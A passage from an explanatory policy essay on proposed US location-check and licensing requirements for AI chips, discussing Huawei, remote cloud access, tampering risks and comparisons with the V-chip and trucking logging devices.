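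The US Commerce Department cannot make Huawei add a location check to its chips, because Huawei, unlike the television makers, does not depend on American customers. In May 2025 the department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules, on the theory that Huawei had relied on American technology to make them, but it has no practical way to enforce that view on sales within China.

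Location checks would also miss people who use chips remotely. A company in Beijing can rent time on a data centre in Malaysia, and every chip there will correctly report that it is in Malaysia. At the December hearing, Scott described reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *Chinese AI Firms Scramble for Nvidia Chips After Huang Exit* (Wright, 2026) reported that Chinese companies that feared tighter export controls were turning to cloud providers abroad in November.

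The June text would require Commerce to look for mechanisms that detect whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows a year later covers only diversion. Finding out who is using a chip would take either checks on the cloud company's customers or much more intrusive reporting from the chip. Without one or the other, remote use could undermine the mandate much as streaming undermined the V-chip.

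Other differences from the earlier cases favour the regulator. A handful of companies hold most AI computing power, so audits and attestations are practical for a large part of it, whereas nobody could have audited the millions of households that bought televisions. Vendors also already ship chips with security processors that can store keys and sign messages, much as Intel and AMD had built a TPM into their processors before Microsoft required one. Adding a location check should therefore cost little.

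AI chip buyers are much better able to tamper with a chip's security features than a household is with a V-chip. They employ firmware engineers, and a smuggling network can pay for that expertise. Trucking companies that bought logging devices to falsify their hours are a closer comparison. Nvidia is unlikely to sell a location check that reports false locations, because it has a reputation to protect, but a small reseller abroad that certified its own inventory might be more tempted.

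Foster told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. This would revive the half of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. A smuggled chip would then stop being useful, rather than just fail a location check. The bill would also bring back the danger Nvidia warned about, that whoever controlled the licences could switch off the chips. It would not affect Huawei's customers in China.
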